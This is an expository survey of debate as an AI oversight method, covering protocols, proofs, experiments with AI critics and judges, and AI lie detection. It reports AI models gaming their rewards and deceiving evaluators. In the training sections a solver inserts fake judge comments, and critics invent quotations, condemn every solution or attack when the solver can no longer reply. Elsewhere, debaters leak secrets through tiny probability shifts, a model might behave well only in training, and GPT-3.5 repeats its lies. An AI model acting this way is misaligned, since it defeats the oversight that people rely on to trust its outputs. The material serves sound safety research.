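Irving and his co-authors proved that debates between perfect players can settle exactly the problems in the class *PSPACE*, the same class that Shamir's single-source proofs cover. Chen and colleagues explain that debate has an advantage because its result still holds when the computation includes questions to a human expert or an outside database.

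Real questions rarely have the structure of a board game, so debaters would break them into smaller claims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example about a large change to a program. One system says that a function returns the wrong value for some input, and the other defends the function step by step. They narrow their dispute to one call to a software library, then to whether the documentation describes the version in use, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

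### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 the AI researcher Beth Barnes reported that when her team tried debate with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. People now call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. According to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, an audio version of her post, the team had no solution to it.

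For example, suppose x is the product of two primes with 1,000 digits each, and a dishonest debater, Alice, claims that x is prime. Her opponent, Bob, can run a fast test which shows that x has factors but not what they are. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he picked into ten smaller ones. It takes about 1,000 rounds to get down to a single number, so Bob's chance of guessing right every time is about one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

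Bisection avoids this problem because the honest source has run the computation and can give the correct state at any point. The debaters here have a quick way to reach the right answer, but it doesn't help them answer the smaller questions. Christiano observes that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, but here neither debater can point it out.

The judge can't solve this by changing who wins when Bob fails to find a flaw. If Bob loses, Alice can win with false arguments, but if Alice loses, a dishonest Bob can defeat true arguments by insisting that they contain a flaw he can't locate. In this example the judge could run the fast test too, but on many questions the debaters may know the answer without being able to demonstrate it to her.

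### Writing out the whole argument

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed one fix in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). Alice must write out the complete argument in steps, each small enough for a person to judge. Bob then points to a step he considers false, and the judge examines only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw in a claim about a vast range of numbers, because she would have to write out every division, which would take longer than the age of the universe.

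An honest debater needs to do little more work than solving the problem would take. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so a person could judge a whole legal contract by reading a fixed number of its sentences.

People are inconsistent, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. At each step Alice estimates the chance that a person would say "yes". The debaters then jointly draw a random number, which neither can control, to decide which answer the argument uses next. If Bob disputes an estimate, the judge asks for many human answers to that question and compares the average with Alice's estimate.

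A constant number of answers can still be large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a formula for the number, which depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in single steps. When the paper's measure of sensitivity is 1, the formula gives about 20 million. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but a practical version would have to work with far fewer answers.

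Writing everything out can also be impossible. An AI system may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can judge may then be far too long for the system to produce. The debaters could explore only a few of its branches, which brings back the problem of the hidden flaw.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

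*Prover-estimator debate* changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false claim. He only has to give reasonable probabilities, and Alice has to show that they are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false among them.
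4. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

At the end, Alice is paid the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and she loses the same amount if she named the wrong direction. She can also earn money earlier if Bob contradicts himself, for example by calling a claim 90% likely and then giving its parts probabilities that make it only 30% likely. Bob loses whatever she gains.

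In the example with prime factors, suppose the smaller factor of x is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges. Bob says that exactly one range contains it, and that each is 90% likely to be empty. Alice could pick a range and say that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the range is empty and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it contains the factor and she loses 0.9. On average she gains

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

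Alice can profit only if she knows something about where the factor is, so Bob doesn't need to find the flaw as long as she can't find it either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, which use d for the number of rounds of splitting and ρ for how sensitive the argument is to errors. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice who can answer every smaller claim, and whose argument is stable enough, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. *Soundness* means that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a reply that limits her average payment to

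(the share of questions she answers correctly) ÷ ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where Bob can make η smaller by doing more computing. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016. If she answers only 60% of questions correctly, Bob can hold her to about 0.009 plus η. Training can therefore reward honesty, but only if η is small enough for this difference to matter.

The computing Bob needs also grows with the number of claims Alice makes at once. With q claims, it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Bob's good strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof builds it by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The proof therefore shows that a strategy of manageable size exists, but training would have to find it another way.

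### Which true arguments fail

The guarantee for an honest Alice requires her argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose Alice makes 99 claims, each that a particular published study supports a drug. The table shows how ρ depends on what the conclusion requires.

| What the conclusion requires | Claims that are true | ρ |
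|---|---|---|
| A majority of the 99 | 66 | about 4 |
| A majority of the 99 | 50 | 50 |
| All 99 | 99 | 99 |

In the first row, 17 of the 66 supporting studies, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. In the other two rows, a single error is enough.

A long mathematical proof is like the last row. Suppose Alice gives a correct proof of 100 steps, and a dishonest Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and each is 99% likely to be right. The proof then looks worthless, but Alice can gain only 0.01 by challenging any one step. Bob's response is the same one that, given honestly, defeats her false argument about prime factors. The protocol can't distinguish the two situations, so it rejects both arguments, which preserves soundness but sacrifices some completeness.

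Alice needs only one stable argument for each true answer, but for some true answers she may not be able to find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems could require formal proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The first version of their paper, from 2025, contained an error in the main theorem. That version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a claim is true given the answers to other claims. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each claim is true considered on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the version of 23 July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

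### How many human judgements a debate needs

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into parts and states which are true. Bob wins at once if he shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks one part at random, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left.

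For example, Alice might falsely claim that a majority of studies support a drug, and say that two-thirds do. She must then have lied about at least a sixth of all the studies. If Bob picks one at random from those she calls supportive, he has at least a one-in-four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of picking a lie. If she had said 50 out of 99, only one of the 50 might be a lie, and Bob might have to check them all to find it, so the protocol doesn't let her make that argument.

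Over d levels, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. This holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate has guarantees only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning it can ask people questions but has no description of how they reach their answers. With ρ = 4 and five levels, 4⁵ is 1,024, and their lower bound implies that Bob and the judge together need at least 922 human judgements to be right 95% of the time in any such protocol. Their own protocol needs about 3,070 to catch a false answer with 95% probability, and Bob needs none of his own. In doubly-efficient debate the judge assesses only one claim, but the lower bound also counts any human judgements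 Bob needs to find the false one. The debaters might also have to write out the entire argument. The table compares what the protocols require when each claim splits into 99.

| Method | Claims that someone has to write out | Claims the judge has to assess |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges every final claim | about 9.5 billion | about 9.5 billion |
| Doubly-efficient debate | about 9.5 billion | 1 |
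| Li and colleagues' protocol, repeated for 95% confidence | about 1.5 million | about 3,070 |

In the new protocol, Bob has to work out how the conclusion depends on the smaller claims, but he doesn't need to know which of them are false. In principle, the checker could do the same calculation and pick the claims herself, without a second source. Chen and colleagues show that a single source can be enough when the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements were wrong. If it would stay the same with 1% of them wrong, one of their methods needs on the order of 100 judgements, provided the source lacks the computing power to break the method's cryptography. They suggest making answers more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, though this works less well if people tend to make the same mistake.

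The number of judgements falls much further if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a question can be answered by a circuit of about a million simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to identify that operation, one bit for its claimed result and two for its inputs, which makes 23 in total. More generally, she needs to read at most log₂(number of operations) + 3 bits. For every problem that debate can efficiently settle, the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the length of the question.

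The 23-bit result is consistent with the lower bound of 922 judgements, because the bound includes Bob's judgements and the 23 bits are only what the judge reads. The result assumes that Bob can find the wrong operation, which he can't do in an obfuscated argument. Opposed sources save the checker the most work when the honest source knows where the lie is. Otherwise she has to return to random checks, and a second source may add little.

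### What an honest debate can still reveal

The protocols described so far protect the judge's verdict on one question, but a debater can still use true statements to influence her other beliefs. Suppose the organiser asks two sources whether her timetable has a clash, and it has eight. The honest source needs to show her only one to prove its case. If it always picks a clash involving the same colleague, she may conclude that he is to blame, even though the debate did not address that question.

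Holland and colleagues study this possibility in doubly-efficient debate with probabilities. They imagine a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe and selects evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. In their mathematical version, Alice knows a secret with two possible values. She raises every probability she reports by a tiny amount Δ if the secret has one value and lowers it by Δ if it has the other.

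Bob can't object to such small errors, so the verdict barely changes. But someone who reads the whole debate can combine the errors to learn about the secret. The information they gain grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until they have learned most of the secret. When the sensitivity measure is 1, as in the calculation that gave 20 million answers, the verdict is safe for any Δ below 1/2,400. With Δ at about that limit, a debate would need several million steps to reveal much of the secret.

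As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a constant shift. The smallest detectable shift falls with the square root of the window's length, so a window of 100 steps can expose shifts a tenth as large as a single step can. In one of their theorems, Alice still wins at least 60% of the time if she reports honest estimates for a true claim, but less than 1% of the time if she shifts them by a detectable amount.

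The judge must do more work to check a longer window. The test also detects only a steady shift in one direction, so a debater might evade it by alternately raising and lowering its estimates in a pattern that an accomplice knows. Holland and colleagues claim only that their remedy limits this particular way of revealing the secret.

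## Experiments with debate and critics

The proofs about debate assume that the judge answers small enough questions correctly. Researchers have tested how well real judges do in trials where people or AI models hear from two debaters, a single consultant or a critic before deciding. Some trials measure whether the judge's verdicts improve, while others use the verdicts to train a model and measure whether it gets better at its task.

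### Debates about a hidden story

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people hard questions about long texts and showed them arguments for competing answers. Reading one or two rounds of argument did not make people's answers significantly more accurate.

A year later Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result with stories that the judge never saw. As Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show the judge certified quotations from it. A judge who guessed would be right half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with two human debaters and 74% of the time with a single human consultant.

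In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories the judges hadn't read. Human judges were right 60% of the time without a debate and 88% of the time after one, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models by having them debate copies of themselves. Judges became more accurate, which earlier attempts at such training hadn't achieved.

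These debaters gave the judge evidence she didn't have. They couldn't forge a quotation, and if one side left out an inconvenient passage, the other had a reason to quote it. But a judge who had the story could have looked up the passage herself, and when experimenters let judges read the text, debate's advantage shrank. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from debaters finding evidence rather than from judges evaluating it better. A 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues supports this interpretation. On maths, coding and logic questions, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone.

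### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues withheld no information from their judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for these aircraft, but someone who believes that none ever existed is likely to think the policy concerned exploratory research.

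Claude Opus 4.5 either argued for both statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each, or acted as a consultant and argued for only one. In total, 507 people took part in five versions of the trial. The percentages imply that 92 of them read an ordinary debate and 80 heard from a consultant. Several AI models also served as judges.

| Judge | Kind of help | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant change |
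|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Of the 92 people in the debate group, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right afterwards. In a group of this size, that final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss, and chance could easily explain the nine-point lead over the people who heard from a consultant. The debate group had also started ten points lower. If some of its first answers were unlucky guesses, part of the rise might have happened without any debate.

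Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate. After a debate, people's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right three-quarters of the time, but they were only about a quarter of all judgements. Combining several people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made almost no difference.

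Sonnet 4 was less accurate after its consultant's advice than before it, and debate didn't improve its accuracy either. Carro and colleagues suggest that the facts were probably already in these models' training data, so an argument could add little. GPT-5.2 did improve, but Gemma, a much smaller model, went from fairly accurate to slightly worse than guessing.

They also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. With Sonnet 4, debate strengthened whichever belief the judge had. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. Both groups moved towards 50%, the accuracy of a judge who always believes the consultant. Instructed beliefs are an imperfect substitute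 for real ones, since the judges were also told to change their minds if they heard strong enough reasons.

On panels of AI judges, copies of one model gave poor second opinions because judges in the minority dropped right answers more often than wrong ones. On panels of seven copies of Sonnet 4, they dropped a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

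### When a critic helps

A second debater can act as a critic, which looks for faults in somebody else's answer without having to defend one of its own. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and in 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code. However, critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

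Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps an AI judge that can already see the whole problem. A stronger model, the proposer, answered a question and argued for its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the answer was right. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer argued for its own answer without a critic.

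Plain accuracy would be a misleading score here. If a proposer is right 74% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is also right 74% of the time without detecting a single error. Elasky and colleagues therefore use *macro-F1*, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two. Each score is

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the answers of one kind that the judge identified, FP those it wrongly put in that group and FN those it missed. The judge that accepts everything gets 0.85 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which averages about 0.43.

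| Proposer and judge | Task | Problems the judge solves itself | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1, in points) | Judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 65.2% | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 59.0% | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
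| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers a sample of correct verdicts. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. The small changes in the last two rows could be due to chance.

Solving a problem and judging a given answer are different abilities. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight but still benefited from a critic. The stronger models solved 60–74% of the problems and judged answers to them with 76–91% accuracy. Evaluation was therefore easier than generation in all five pairs, as Leike would expect, including the two in which the critic made no difference.

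Debate helped in the pairs where the critic judged answers better than a judge that saw the answer alone. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was about as good as that judge or slightly worse, so the judge had nothing to gain from its opinion. The judges in those two pairs also checked less themselves once they had a critic's opinion to summarise, and the drop was much steeper for gpt-oss-20B than for Qwen3-4B. The conference organiser could make the same mistake if she asked a colleague to look over her timetable and then reported his opinion without opening it herself.

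In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. One critique provided nearly all the benefit. Judges who saw only the first statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account with an added maths task, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) say instead that the judge must be above a certain level of ability. The two explanations are hard to separate because the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. In the discussion of that account, a reader pointed out that a critic from the same model family as the judge may overlook the same errors.

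No one in this trial was trying to deceive the judge. The critic could agree with the proposer, and the experimenters never assigned it a false position. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge in effect adopted the critic's opinion. This works well with an honest critic, but the trial doesn't show what would happen with a dishonest one.

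### Training a model against an AI judge

Developers can replace the human raters in RLHF with an AI judge, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). If the judge makes systematic mistakes, training favours outputs that exploit them, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and didn't change during training. They compared three kinds of reward:

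1. In the one-sided baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
2. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.
3. In a third version, the reward came from comparing the answer with the true one.

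They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and FN are right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. The result is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.73. Suppose the model then learns tricks that persuade the judge to accept 74 right solutions and 20 wrong ones. The model's reward rises from 75% to 94% and the judge's MCC falls to 0.34, although the model still solves only 75 problems.

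In the one-sided baseline, the model learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's accuracy peaked and then declined, while its reward kept rising.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of its peak accuracy. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues note that their statistics overstate how certain the critic's small gain in peak accuracy is, and they consider the stability more important. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked,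 so she wouldn't know when to stop training without a critic.

### Why the critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long responses. A critic that always wins makes the reward useless for training the solver, since right and wrong solutions both earn nothing. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

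The 150-word limit is too short to explain some real errors, and it didn't make the critic honest. Some versions of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded more for rejecting them, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. It usefully pointed out skipped steps but also quibbled about wording. When the experimenters weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning and its response, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable, although its replies became aggressive, with bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

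Christiano's view that people can easily confirm a flaw once somebody has pointed it out seems less likely to hold for a judge like this. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for telling right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth instead, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. The judge also had to rule on the final answer, so it might have to solve the problem itself even after the critic pointed out a flaw in the reasoning.

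Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes revealed this by mentioning the instruction. But right answers won the judge's approval more easily, so training soon overrode the instruction, with or without a critic. This is encouraging, but they call it a mild test. A model that had learned to behave well whenever it was in training might also pass.

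### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a more worrying result from a similar experiment, reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B to solve competition maths problems and criticise solutions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

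The solver nevertheless kept improving, and with the weak judge it did better than a solver trained without a critic. This is possible because training depends on how often the judge accepts right solutions compared with wrong ones. Suppose the judge once accepted 90% of right solutions and 60% of wrong ones, but now accepts 30% and 5%. Training still favours right solutions, but anyone who relied on the verdicts would reject 70% of them. A critic like this may therefore be acceptable for training a model even if it makes the verdicts a very poor guide to whether the model's work can be trusted.

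Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, which rewarded the critic only for rejection and let it speak last. But the critic in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues was also rewarded only for rejection and also spoke last, so these rules can't fully explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues also used a word limit, a more capable judge and harder problems. Harder problems matter because a critic needs real errors to point out. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that makes only valid objections can win at most 5% of the time against an accurate judge, so it can gain a lot by learning to mislead. Wells and colleagues also plotted results from a single random starting point, and another run might look different.

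Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* describes a substitute for training, which takes a lot of compute. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and the judge scores every combination. The researchers then calculate which solution would win if the solver submitted the best of ten random attempts. The judge's top-scoring solution wins about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and otherwise the winner is usually another solution that the judge scores highly.

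On programming questions, choosing the answers the judge preferred lowered the solver's accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Also choosing the most effective critiques made almost no further difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic, which didn't learn alongside the solver, was no better than none. Choosing the best of ten attempts puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run, which gives the solver time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main experiment and accepts that a better critic might help under more pressure.

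### Rhetoric that sways human judges

AI judges aren't the only ones with weaknesses that a debater can exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective mysteries. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The experimenters then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias:

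- *Anchoring* relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear first.
- *Verbosity* makes an argument longer.
- *Fallacies* are errors of logic that readers often overlook.
- *Jargon* makes an argument sound more expert without adding any reasons.

Together, these changes shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. The estimated effects of the individual changes ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show which changes worked. It may also overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

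The tricks helped both the truthful and the deceptive side. If both debaters used them equally, the effects might cancel out. But a truthful debater can win by citing evidence, so it may have less reason to learn them. Only about 30% of people correctly noticed which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other people.

People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but they used only four stories and kept the same order within each, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found the opposite bias in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, where an AI judge deciding debates about moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion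 favoured the side that spoke second. Having both sides submit their arguments at the same time removes the advantage of replying last.

The same 2025 experiment tested the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The models won more often when they argued for what they seemed to believe, which supports the assumption. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those against the debater's apparent belief more highly, especially for clarity and relevance. When the models could pick a side, they tended to choose the one they expected the judge to prefer. The advantage of arguing for one's own belief also gives little protection against honest errors, because a debater that sincerely believes something false would have it too.

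### Why the trials disagree

Researchers use the word "debate" for trials that differ in several important ways.

| Trial | Judge | Hidden from the judge | Do experimenters assign a false side? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | A story | Yes | Consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People and AI models | A story | Yes | Judge without the story, consultancy |
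| Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024 | AI models | An article in some tasks, nothing in others | Yes, except in open versions | Judge alone, consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People and AI models | Nothing | Yes | Judge's own earlier answer, consultancy |
| Elasky and colleagues, 2026 | AI models | Nothing | No | Open consultancy |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | AI model | Nothing | No, except in one test | Training without a critic, training on true answers |
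| Wells and colleagues, 2026 | AI models | Nothing | No | Training without a critic, training on true answers |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | AI models | Nothing | No | Selection without a critic |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | People | A detective story | Yes | The same debate without the trick |

Debaters can help most when they have evidence that the judge lacks, as in the trials by Michael and Khan. Liu and colleagues also hid the story from their judges, but the judges did little better than guessing overall. The choice was unusually hard because the researchers had picked as the innocent suspect the person whom readers of the mystery most often thought guilty. When nothing is hidden, debate can help the judge only by improving its reasoning. If an AI judge already answers 85% of the questions correctly, debate could spoil more of its answers than it could correct.

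Assigning false positions also changes the baseline against which debate is measured. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the programming problems, so a judge who believed everything it said would be right 73.7% of the time if it argued for its own answers, but only 50% of the time if experimenters gave it the wrong side in half the cases. A debate that left the judge 65% accurate would look harmful compared with the first consultant and helpful compared with the second. The two consultants correspond to *d* values of 0 and 0.5 in the earlier notation, so the right comparison depends on how likely the real source is to deceive.

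The gap in ability between judge and debaters may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Carro and colleagues note that in the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues' own AI judges roughly fit this pattern, since Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debater and Gemma too weak to follow it. Their human judges fit less well, because they probably knew the least about the topics and still improved. Carro and colleagues didn't vary the gap deliberately and treat the explanation as tentative.

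Most of these debates were also too short to contain an obfuscated argument. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou have started testing prover–estimator debate with trained models on longer texts. When experimenters assigned the false positions, debaters couldn't choose to lie only on the questions where a particular judge was easiest to fool. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average rather than worst-case performance.

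## Looking for signs that the source is lying

A judge in a debate still has to work out which claim is true. She could instead try to find out whether the source believes its own claim, by studying how it behaves or, if it is an AI model, the calculations inside it. This might work even where she can't observe the facts. The conference organiser can't see that a speaker has privately agreed to be in another city, but if the source knows about the agreement, its behaviour may reveal that it knows.

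### How well people detect lies

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who assessed statements in real time without special training or equipment. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they leaned towards believing what they heard.

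According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo also found that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best individuals were right about 75% of the time, but with so many people taking part, guessing alone would have produced some scores that high.

In experiments like these, half the statements are usually lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines the effects of this convention. If only one statement in ten were a lie and the judges' habits stayed the same, they would be right about 60% of the time, while someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time.

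*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) considers two explanations for such poor results. People may look for the wrong signs, or liars may give few reliable signs. Both problems could be smaller with an AI model. Researchers can collect thousands of its lies and use a computer to find which signs matter. They can also replay a conversation as often as they like and examine the numbers inside the model.

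### Asking follow-up questions

A checker can ask the same question in several ways and compare the answers. If they conflict, at least one is false, although the checker may not know which. An honest model that is unsure may also contradict itself, and a model that lies consistently will pass.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeated its lies more than 80% of the time when they asked about them. It never admitted a lie when they asked, "Did you just lie?" They had more success with questions that had nothing to do with the suspected lie:

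1. The detector starts with a conversation that ends in the suspect answer.
2. It adds one of 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, records the model's reply and resets the conversation. It does the same with each of the other questions.
3. It counts each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, multiplies the replies by weights learned from known lies and truths, and adds them up, along with a constant, to get a number z.
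4. It turns z into a probability that the suspect answer was a lie, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Some of the questions were about lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", and some were about simple facts. Others had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The detector doesn't need information about whether the suspect answer is true.

Researchers usually score such detectors by the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-3.5, using lies it told when instructed to, and got an AUC close to 1 on new questions. In role-play where the model had a reason to lie but wasn't told to, such as selling a phone with a poor battery, the AUC was 0.76. When the model agreed with a wrong answer the user had suggested,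 the AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing. A version that used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the replies raised this to 0.74.

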